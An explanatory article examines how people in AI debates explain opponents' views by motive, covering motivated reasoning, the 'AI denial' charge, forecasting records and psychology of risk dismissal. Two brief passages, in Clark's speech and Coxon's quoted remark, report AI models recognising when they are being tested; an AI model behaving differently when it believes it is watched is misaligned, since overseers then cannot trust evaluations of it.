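# Explaining disagreement about AI by motive: denial, envy, fear and self-interest

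## What it means to explain a disagreement by motive

Motive attribution means explaining someone's view by an emotion, an interest or a loyalty rather than by the reasons the person gives. It is common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who disagree about what AI systems can do and how much harm they may cause also have a theory about why the other side is mistaken. They may say that doubters cannot face the truth, that people who warn about AI are frightened or want attention, or that people who build the systems are protecting their income.

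An exchange from October 2025 is typical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech about the systems that companies like his are building. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, we turn on the light and find real creatures, powerful and hard to predict. His reasons included a decade in which more computing power had kept producing new abilities, and tests in which Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as if it knew that it was a tool. He also attributed a motive to people who disagree, writing that many of them "desperately want to believe" that the creatures are only clothes, and that some are spending heavily to persuade the public of it.

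David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on the social network X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Sacks added that the resulting rush of state laws was hurting startups. Three days later, the journalist Reed Albergotti questioned the motives of Sacks's side. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that safety talk is a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

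None of these diagnoses settles whether AI systems are hard to predict. Clark's at least came with an argument. The sentences Pietsch quoted from Sacks are about Anthropic's conduct and do not address that argument.

### Motivated reasoning

Many such diagnoses rely on the psychological idea of motivated reasoning, which is largely unconscious reasoning that leans toward a conclusion the person wants to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed decades of experiments and proposed that motives change which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use when they consider a question. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.

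Kunda distinguishes between two goals people can have when they reason. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and so puts in more effort and uses the methods that seem best. This does not always help, since someone who trusts a bad method will apply it more diligently. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and so searches memory for facts and rules that support it and combines them into a case that ought to convince a neutral observer. In Kunda's example, someone who wants to believe they are academically successful recalls past successes more readily than failures. They do not notice that their search was one-sided, or that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different answer.

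People come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's phrase, and when they cannot build a plausible case they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. She also suggested that a motive may only lead a person to ask slanted questions, such as whether the method is faulty, the researcher incompetent or the results weak. Ordinary reasoning then biases the answer toward yes, because people tend to look for instances that fit whatever hypothesis they are testing. A careful sceptic with no stake would ask the same questions about an AI company's announcement, which is a large part of why the bias is so hard to see from outside.

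Wanting a particular answer is therefore not enough to make someone a motivated reasoner. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out that a person can care a great deal about being right and still hope for a certain result. As is common, they reserve the term for cases in which that hope outweighs the concern for being right.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because a motivated reasoner believes what they say. Disputants often confuse the two. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who moved from neuroscience to AI safety, notes that people sometimes use the term for deliberately one-sided argument, while the academic literature reserves it for an unconscious bias. Under the academic definition, Clark's phrase "want to believe" is a charge of motivated reasoning, while Sacks's word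 "strategy" is a charge of deliberate planning. The two charges need different evidence. Private messages in which Anthropic's leaders called the danger invented would support Sacks's charge and show that motivated reasoning was the wrong explanation.

Ignorance also differs from motivated reasoning. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and thinks AI cannot do mathematics may just be out of date, and newer information would correct them. According to Kunda, motivated reasoners already have knowledge that could support the opposite conclusion but fail to recall it.

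Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motive. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Motivated reasoning is one cause, but the bias also appears when people have no stake in the answer. The World Economic Forum (2016) illustrates this with a puzzle in which people test a rule about the letters and numbers on a set of cards, and relatively few choose the card that could prove the rule false. The difference matters for AI because people can expect an outcome they don't want. A researcher who has predicted catastrophe for ten years may read every new incident as confirmation while hoping to be wrong.

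### Emotion, material interest and identity

The emotions that people usually allege as motives in this dispute are fear, envy and grief. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described mathematicians reacting with grief and anger to AI's sudden success in their field. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, sorted colleagues' reactions under the stages of grief, with the caveat that "We are not all grieving". It placed the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members commit to not publishing AI-generated work, under "denial". The label fits loosely, since denial means refusing to accept a conclusion because accepting it would be painful, and a mathematician can fully accept that AI proves theorems and still refuse to use it.

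People also use emotion to explain why a view spreads. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) wrote that one researcher's public warning spread partly because "fear sells". That claim is about the audience and doesn't explain why the researcher believed the warning.

Material interest covers salary, investment and livelihood. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász stated his own interest openly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), writing that mathematicians, "me included", fear for their jobs. Fear for a job is both an emotion and a material interest, so these kinds of motive overlap.

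Identity includes loyalty to a group and standing as an expert. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* lists attachment to a theory, group membership, and a self-image as farsighted or as willing to face doom. It also lists the wish to look forward to a bright future, so motives could bias beliefs about AI risk in either direction. Some psychologists suspect that identity underlies the other kinds of motive too. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy and reasons the finding away. They leave open whether the drinker is protecting a pleasure or an identity as a coffee drinker. A programmer who doubts AI-written code could likewise be protecting a salary or a sense of being good at something difficult, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

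### The steps of a motive attribution

Explaining a disagreement by motive involves four steps, though they can all fit into one remark. The critic judges the opponent wrong, proposes a motive, attributes the opponent's view to that motive, and discounts the view.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, traced the warning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and part of which prioritizes preventing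 an AI catastrophe.

*Judging the opponent wrong* takes evidence about how AI systems behave and whether their developers can control them. Nothing in Coxon's biography is evidence on either question. Goertzel does outline the reasoning he thinks is behind the warning, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligent system could have any goal, and that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, leads an agent to seize resources. He adds that he has written about these ideas at length elsewhere. Many critics explain an opponent's motives without first showing that the opponent is wrong, a habit that C. S. Lewis named Bulverism.

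*Proposing a motive* requires evidence that the person has the motive and that it pushes them toward the view in question. Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college that has reportedly taken effective-altruist money, and his 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds the movement. He puts the scholarship at about $20,000 but concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". If correct, these facts show that Coxon had contact with the movement, but they are weak evidence that money motivated him. The widely reported version of the story is evidence against that motive, because in it Coxon left the company two months before his shares would have vested.

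*Tracing the view to the motive* is harder, because the critic needs some reason to think the person would have believed something else without the motive. For groups, Kunda proposed giving people with opposite wishes the same message and comparing their responses. But a difference may come from what they already believed rather than what they wanted. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore warn against "too hot" explanations, which assume a motive without showing that it affected the person's view, and "too cold" ones, which ignore motives.

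For a single person, critics use rougher checks. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) applied three to the charge that AI companies talk up the danger for profit. He asked whether experts without the motive agree, whether the view came before the money, and whether the scheme would be profitable. On timing, he pointed to a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Goertzel also relies on timing, but uses it to cast doubt on a person's stated reasons. He argues that Coxon belonged to the movement before he trained large models, so the work cannot be what first alarmed him. Both uses are reasonable but limited. An early belief counts against a motive that arrived later, such as a salary. If a belief and a loyalty arrived together, timing cannot show whether the loyalty caused the belief,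 because people also join movements whose arguments they already find convincing.

Juhász's case is a good reason not to infer the third step from the second. He admits he has the motive, yet he argues that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be more public knowledge, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

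*Discounting the view* requires a reason to think that it rested on the speaker's word. An undisclosed loyalty makes Coxon's testimony worth less to a listener who believed him because he had worked inside the labs. The loyalty would change little if he had pointed to a test result that anyone could check. Goertzel grants that Coxon's alarm "seems heartfelt", so his complaint is about how Coxon presented himself, and Coxon's warning could be true even if that presentation was misleading.

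### Capability claims and risk claims

Anyone who explains a disagreement by motive also has to specify which claim is in dispute, and in the AI debate two kinds are easy to confuse. A capability claim is about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do. A risk claim is about how likely AI is to cause grave harm, up to human extinction. Clark separates the two in a speech where he calls himself a technology optimist, because he expects AI to go very far, and also says that he is "deeply afraid".

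Clark and Coxon both think AI is powerful and dangerous. Opponents of people who hold this view usually attribute it to fear, a desire for status or group loyalty, and also to money if the speaker works for an AI company. Alexander lists three versions of the money explanation: the warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or help secure rules that shut out competitors. Fear and salesmanship are hard to combine as explanations for the same warning, because a frightened person believes it and a salesman may not.

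Others think AI is powerful and welcome it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising the use of AI in their field. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed and that AI is the next chapter. He answered the medallists' arguments without discussing their motives. His optimism was about mathematics, so it is not evidence of his views on extinction. People who do dismiss that larger danger are often accused of protecting an investment. Alexander himself notes in a parenthesis that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, but he doesn't apply to LeCun any of the checks he applies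 to Amodei.

A person can also doubt both AI's power and its danger. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that apocalyptic predictions of job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", Fortune (2025) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Critics explain doubts about AI's capabilities as Clark's speech does, by saying that the doubters believe what they wish were true. When the doubter's own skill is at stake, critics also cite envy or a threatened livelihood.

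Finally, a person may be unimpressed by the grand claims about AI and still think it harmful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is sceptical of the extinction warnings and sees the companies themselves, including their effect on the environment, as the greater threat. A system does not need to be very intelligent to do that kind of damage. Critics in this group can be accused of denial like other doubters, and they make accusations of their own. Marx says that the companies profit from frightening stories, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction scenario as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

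People can also answer one accusation about motive with another. After Coxon's resignation, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting this story for "less-than-pure" reasons, but granted that many of the groups spreading warnings are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

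## The claim that people who doubt AI's abilities are in denial or envious

The idea that people doubt machines can think because they find the prospect painful is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a human when answering typed questions, and he considered the objections he expected. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He admitted that people seldom say this so openly, but he thought it affected "most of us who think about it at all", because people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do and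 are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection, but wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate" and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing answered the objections from theology, mathematics and consciousness with arguments, not just with this diagnosis, and he explained one common kind of doubt without appealing to emotion. Some people accept everything machines have already done but insist that they will never do some further thing, such as learn from experience or do something really new. He attributed this to "scientific induction", in which people generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to the mistake of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French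 is silly.

He also hinted at how to tell the two kinds of doubter apart. He thought people who held the Heads in the Sand objection would "probably not be interested in any criteria", so no test result would satisfy them. Someone who has only generalised from bad machines should change their mind after seeing a good one.

A year later Turing made a second remark that is easily confused with the first. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, he predicted great opposition from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He thought they would probably be mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. But in that passage he had asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible, and he was predicting who would object to building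 them. A person who fears losing a job to a machine already believes that the machine can do the job. That fear directly explains hostility, but it explains doubt only if it becomes so unpleasant that the person stops believing the machine can do the job.

### Denial as a stage of grief

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, argues that people who doubt AI's abilities are in denial. He made the case in *The rise of AI denialism*, which Big Think published in late 2025, and again in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He says AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier and is still improving fast. He cites a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had raised their AI investment in 2025. Yet pundits were declaring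 that progress had stalled, that the boom was a bubble and that the output was "slop". Rosenberg concludes that the public believes this because it wants to, and he calls the bubble story "a societal defense mechanism". In his view, people are grieving over the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy" on Earth, and denial is the first stage of that grief.

Rosenberg calls denial a reasonable reaction and says that he too feels AI is getting too smart too fast. He says denial tends to focus on creativity and emotional intelligence, which people like to think machines will never have. Some critics reply that real creativity needs inner motivation. He finds this circular, because it defines creativity by how humans experience it and ignores the quality of the work. He adds that a machine that produces original work as good as a professional's will hurt creative jobs whether or not it has motives.

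The investment figures he cites are weaker evidence than they look, because they reflect what companies expect, and many companies can be wrong at once. His account of how the mood turned also has little to do with grief. He traces the change to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, when mostly casual users judged the system by its surface flaws. On that account, the users' lack of information is enough to explain their mistake, without a defence mechanism.

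The grief model comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, whose five stages are denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Rosenberg was not the first to apply it to AI. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* used the stages to sort theories of AI, and the web designer Brad Frost wrote in *Grief in the AI Age* that AI had set off a real grief response in many people, including himself. Such reports are good evidence that people grieve over AI, but they don't show that grief makes people doubt what AI can do.

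Mathematicians' reactions in September 2026 suggest that people can be distressed about AI without doubting its abilities. Baker (2026) wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He said that some colleagues had been "in denial", insisting that AI was overhyped and that the old ways could continue. He also quotes a colleague who was not in denial, Josephine Yu, who is sad because she expects machines to dominate the mathematical conversation and thinks AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Baker describes himself as angry, in mourning and excited all at once. Like Yu, he grieves because he accepts what AI can do, and he expects it soon to be as creative as the best human mathematicians.

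A defender of the grief model could answer that Yu has reached a later stage, but then the model fits every reaction. Doubt counts as denial, complaint as anger and sadness as depression, and only agreement counts as recovery. The model can also be used against optimists. Baker wondered whether his own habit of looking for the good in AI was "really just a coping mechanism".

### Three beliefs under one label

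In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three forms of denialism and answers each.

The first doubt is that AI is incompetent. Mounk grants that chatbots still failed at some tasks, such as finding a half-remembered quotation, where they tended to invent a perfect fake. But he says they rivalled all but the most gifted humans in translation, coding, medical diagnosis and much else. The second is that a chatbot is only a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. He accepts that the systems work by prediction, but argues that if they do in a moment what took skilled people weeks, they will change the world however they do it. He adds that human thought may rest on pattern-matching too. The third is that AI won't matter much to the economy.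 He argues that a technology which changes many industries at once brings gains slowly, because firms have to reorganise before they can use it. He dismisses all of this doubt as "little more than cope", slang for a comforting self-deception, and warns that nobody can refuse to face reality forever.

The diagnosis fits some of the three beliefs better than others. The first is about what AI can do, and by late 2026 it is wrong for a very wide range of tasks. The second is mostly about how AI works. Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), replied that the parrot description is true whatever the systems can do, because it describes their mechanism. A person could hold that belief and accept every benchmark result, although deBoer himself also took it to mean that the models cannot reason. The third is a forecast about firms and regulators as much as about AI, and Mounk's own account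 of slow reorganisation gives a doubter a good reason to expect little economic effect for years.

Mounk names one denialist, Jia Tolentino, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that AI was "frankly gross to me" and that she had never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and boasts of never having ridden one. Her remarks show disgust and little direct experience of chatbots, but denial would require her to have seen what a chatbot can do and been unable to accept it. Mounk also admits that he finds it hard to act on his belief that AI is underhyped. If he can be convinced and carry on much as before, other people's inaction is poor evidence that they are in denial.

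deBoer then gave Mounk the same treatment. He argued that the hunger for deliverance through AI is emotional, and that it comes from unhappiness with modern life and the natural belief that one's own time must be special. He also guessed at a private motive, suggesting that Mounk had language models do most of his writing and felt judged by Tolentino's abstention. Mounk objected strongly and called the sentence libellous. deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk did not use AI in that way, though he still thought the guess a natural one. Most guesses about an opponent's motives are too vague for anyone to correct. This one was specific enough to check, and it was wrong.

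### Livelihood and professional standing

A version of the charge that relies less on hidden grief comes from a 2026 essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, including the philosopher Joshua May. They are professors and students at Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab, and they wrote it as an adversarial collaboration, or joint work by people who disagree. Their views of AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They think AI executives have probably "drunk their own Kool-Aid", and they say the same of the critics. AI has flooded teachers and editors with machine-written text, and it is taking work from freelance writers, translators and illustrators. It may also devalue the kind of knowledge on which academics and artists base their status. Kumar and colleagues argue that people in that position feel a strong need to condemn AI, so they lower their standards and accept weak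 arguments against it. They cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

Kumar and colleagues support their claim about motive with inconsistencies that it would explain. They point out that data centres existed for decades, but environmental objections to them surged only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. They also note that intellectuals who now call AI training theft used to defend file-sharing, remixes and fan fiction against strict copyright. These observations are useful, but they have other possible explanations. Objections to data centres may have grown because the industry's expected demand grew, and the essay itself reports projections that the environmental toll will double or triple within five years. A writer may also feel differently about a company copying a whole library than about a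 fan copying a song.

Most of this concerns hostility to AI. The taxi driver in Bloom's comparison may resent Uber, but he doesn't doubt that it can get a passenger to the airport. The criticism in the essay that bears most directly on AI's abilities is that language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work. The authors partly explain that criticism another way, saying that many critics have used only models that are several years out of date. They add that adopting a view because respected people in one's own circle hold it is "probably rational". They also deny that a motive refutes an argument, and they spend most of the essay on the arguments themselves. While granting what the critics get right about the arts and humanities, they write that models on their own are "incapable of cutting-edge research or writing". By that autumn AI was solving open problems in mathematics,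 which suggests that even authors who set out to correct for bias against AI can set its limits too low.

Keren Shahar, who teaches people to use generative AI, argues that AI threatens people's identity. In Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI*, she describes chief executives and professors who tell her that AI is a toy, because they tried it yesterday and it wrote nonsense. She says they are afraid that the expertise they spent a lifetime building will become worthless, not that they will go hungry, so they go "error hunting" and take comfort in each mistake they find. This explains why people whose money is safe would still play AI down, which a threat to income cannot explain. But a person who tries a system and gets nonsense has learned something true, if only about one system and one request. Shahar treats the report as a symptom of denial without saying whether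 the output was nonsense. A careful buyer would also hunt for errors. Experiments are needed to test whether a threat to people's work or identity lowers their estimate of AI, because anecdotes like hers cannot settle it.

### Envy

Signed, dated examples of people attributing doubt about AI's abilities to envy are rare. justanubhav (2025) came close in *AI aversion*, a blog post published on 23 September, writing that most outrage against AI is about "discomfort, envy, and a refusal to accept that the world moves on". But the post is about outrage over art, jobs and corporate profit, and it gives no evidence that any particular critic is envious. The blogger also writes that a job which AI can easily replace never had much value to society, which takes AI's abilities for granted, as do many of the people the remark insults.

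The fear and envy explanations predict different behaviour, because fear is about what a person may lose and envy is about what someone else has. A machine is hard to envy because it enjoys nothing, so the targets of envy would normally be the people who own AI, use it well or get the credit for what it does.

If a doubter fears for their income, a permanent post should calm them and make them more willing to credit AI, whereas an envious doubter could be secure and still resent a rival's success. Suppose a mathematician judges the same computer-generated proof twice, once believing that it came from a competitor's well-funded laboratory and once believing that it came from a stranger. A mathematician who fears replacement should give the same verdict both times, because the machine is equally able in both cases, but an envious one should judge the proof more harshly when it seems to be the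 competitor's. Sharing the tool gives an envious person some of what they lacked, but a frightened person may become more frightened on seeing how well it works.

Envy is also more likely to make people belittle a result than disbelieve it. An envious person can accept a result and say that its makers owe it to computing power or took the ideas from others. Baker's complaints are roughly of this kind. He writes that the Navier–Stokes result felt like a loss, partly because much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas, and partly because the proof took millions of dollars' worth of computing on models nobody outside OpenAI could use. He does not play down AI's abilities, though, and he uses the tools enthusiastically in his own research. Someone looking for envy could find it in his complaints, but anyone can check whether the coverage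 left those names out. He also reports that students and researchers without permanent posts are "freaking out", while for him, at his stage of career, AI is "a fantastic tool", which is the pattern to expect from fear about jobs.

### What the critics reply

The computational linguist Emily Bender answered Rosenberg in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (January 2026). She says the word "denialism" wrongly implies that opponents of AI are afraid, under-informed or engaged in wishful thinking, when they are rejecting a project. Her examples include activists who fight data centres, labour organisers who resist technology imposed on workers, and artists who object to the use of their work. She makes a similar complaint about the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam are staying out of the conversation about reducing its harms. Bender, who had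 co-written the book *The AI Con*, replied that she was taking part on her own terms.

This is a good answer for people who object to what companies are doing. A union can oppose automation because the automation works, and no benchmark result would show that the union was in denial. The answer is weaker when critics make claims about what AI can do. Bender also rejects the premises that AI "is a thing" and that it has "promise", and what a system can do is partly a question of fact. Mollick had proposed settling such questions by having critics try as hard as they could to make AI work before concluding that it doesn't. Bender declined, saying that it is not her job to test companies' products for them. That is a fair choice about how to spend her time and not evidence of denial, but a critic who declines to test a system has less basis for saying what it cannot do.

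In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens replies that Rosenberg's Big Think essay quotes dismissive opinions without naming anyone who holds them. He also argues that Rosenberg makes ordinary disagreement look like a psychological problem by moving from "denialism" to "denial". Denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, as someone would if they said that AI systems never improve, while denial is a common response to distress. Stevens has his own commitments as a fellow of the Discovery Institute, whose AI centre promotes the idea of human exceptionalism, but his complaint about the missing names is correct. Without a name, readers can't find out what the person had read or tried, or whether they later changed their mind.

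### Being wrong about the pace of AI

Rosenberg and Mounk both argue that the doubters got it wrong despite strong evidence, so something other than evidence must have moved them. The doubters were wrong about the pace of progress, but denial is a weaker explanation if people with no reason to be in denial did no better.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

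| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
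| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered in December 2024, and all had published at leading AI conferences. Their field gains money and prestige when AI advances, so self-interest should have pushed their guesses toward early dates. The guesses were still about 28 years too late. In March 2025, Todd argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Yet he put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".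 Marcus was wrong, but Todd and the typical AI researcher had also expected slower progress than actually occurred.

Todd's account of his forecasting mistakes doesn't involve any wish to be right about AI's limits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. After seeing 2% become 4%, someone who expects two more points at each step will predict 10% three steps later, while someone who expects doubling will predict 32%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

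Suppose that everyone in denial underestimates AI, and that 80% of people who are not in denial underestimate it too. An underestimate is then 1.25 times as likely from someone in denial as from someone who is not, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that a certain doubter was in denial should raise it to about 24% on learning that the doubter had guessed too low. The 80% is invented, but if it is roughly right, the error is very weak evidence of denial. Rosenberg could reply that the whole of society is in denial, including forecasters. That would make the error easier to explain, but it would no longer explain why doubters and believers disagree.

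Other checks of past forecasts suggest that Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong for some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. These forecasts were made for the same year, which left less time for errors about the trend to grow. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, most experts had also been surprised earlier, by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

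Overconfidence is another ordinary source of error. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow and conflicting that at most half could be right, even though anyone could have guaranteed success by answering "between 0 and 100". The same overconfidence appeared on every question.

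The scores are also evidence against treating all doubt as one mistake. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd confirms that there was none. In the short run, the third of Mounk's forms of denialism was a better forecast than the first, even though the AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. Large errors were not associated with an obvious financial interest either. Company leaders had the most to gain from exaggeration, but by Todd's count a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. The leaders may have been biased, but they could also see what was happening in their own laboratories.

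A doubter's response to a wrong forecast is better evidence of denial than the forecast itself, as Turing's remark about criteria implies. Todd changed his method within a year. Baker says he does not know whether the colleagues he called "in denial" still think AI is overhyped after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He adds that the controversy over the announcement has probably given their view more support for now.

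## The claim that people who dismiss AI risk are in denial or protecting their interests

A person can accept everything that AI has achieved and still think that talk of human extinction is absurd. People who fear an AI catastrophe often explain this view psychologically. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, collects many such explanations. PauseAI asks activists to be patient with people who cope by denial, because "we all do it to some extent".

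### Dissonance, dread and the expectation of normal life

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. According to PauseAI, most people believe that technology is easy to control, that smart people are in charge and that their children will grow old. Scientists' warnings of extinction conflict with all these beliefs. People can end the discomfort by giving up the beliefs, or by deciding that scientists give these warnings because they take money from big tech, belong to a cult or want attention. On this account, people who dismiss AI risk attribute bad motives to others to protect themselves. But the theory does not predict which way someone will resolve the conflict. An activist who has given up a career to prevent extinction would feel the same discomfort when faced with a good argument that the danger is small.

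A simpler explanation is that believing in catastrophe is painful. Someone hears the warning, feels dread, and gets relief from any thought that makes the warning seem false, so they return to those thoughts whenever the subject comes up. PauseAI says people are especially prone to this when the bad news is about their own death.

Normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, differs from denial in that it doesn't depend on a thought being painful. Someone who dismisses AI risk because of normalcy bias should also doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases, while someone who is only avoiding a painful thought has no reason to doubt the cures. A person who expects the cures but dismisses the danger is therefore more likely to be in denial than one who doubts both.

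PauseAI also lists two ordinary reasons for doubt that are not biases: every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and most new technologies have done more good than harm. The first is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction that came true.

PauseAI adds professional pride as a motive for people who build AI. It quotes an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, explains why he had not thought about the danger sooner. He says it is hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of work might threaten humanity, and that "I didn't want to think too much about it". Few people volunteer a motive that counts against their own past judgement, so the admission deserves some weight. But Bengio was explaining why he had paid little attention to the arguments, not why someone would examine and reject them. *Facing AI extinction*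 (2023), an essay by a researcher with ten years in the field, gives a more ordinary explanation for the same inattention. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

### Evacuations and a shuttle launch

To support its account of normalcy bias, PauseAI says that about 80% of people show symptoms of it in a disaster. Its examples of symptoms range from ignoring a tornado to shaking hands early in the COVID pandemic, a category so wide that the percentage means little. PauseAI also says that survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack waited six minutes on average before leaving, and that around 1,000 people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. It took those figures from a popular article, not a study of the evacuation.

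Researchers who did study it agree that many people delayed, but they give a more specific reason. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of the research, reports that in several independent studies people who felt in more danger left sooner. Kuligowski, one of the researchers, interviewed survivors and found that their sense of danger depended on the cues they received. Some felt at risk as soon as they noticed the impact. Others noticed weaker signs, or noticed strong ones later, and so decided later. A few were alarmed at first but calmed down when the next signs were milder.

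People also evacuate faster when they have better information. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station, where clearing the station took up to nine minutes with only an alarm, and between one and seven minutes when people got instructions from voice announcements, staff or visual displays. Many people who are slow to leave in such drills are waiting to find out what is happening rather than refusing to believe it.

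The same could be true of AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Most people never see this for themselves and hear about it from someone they have no particular reason to trust.

PauseAI's examples are also weak because it chose disasters that happened. People also finish an email when the alarm turns out to be a drill, but people don't usually call that a bias.

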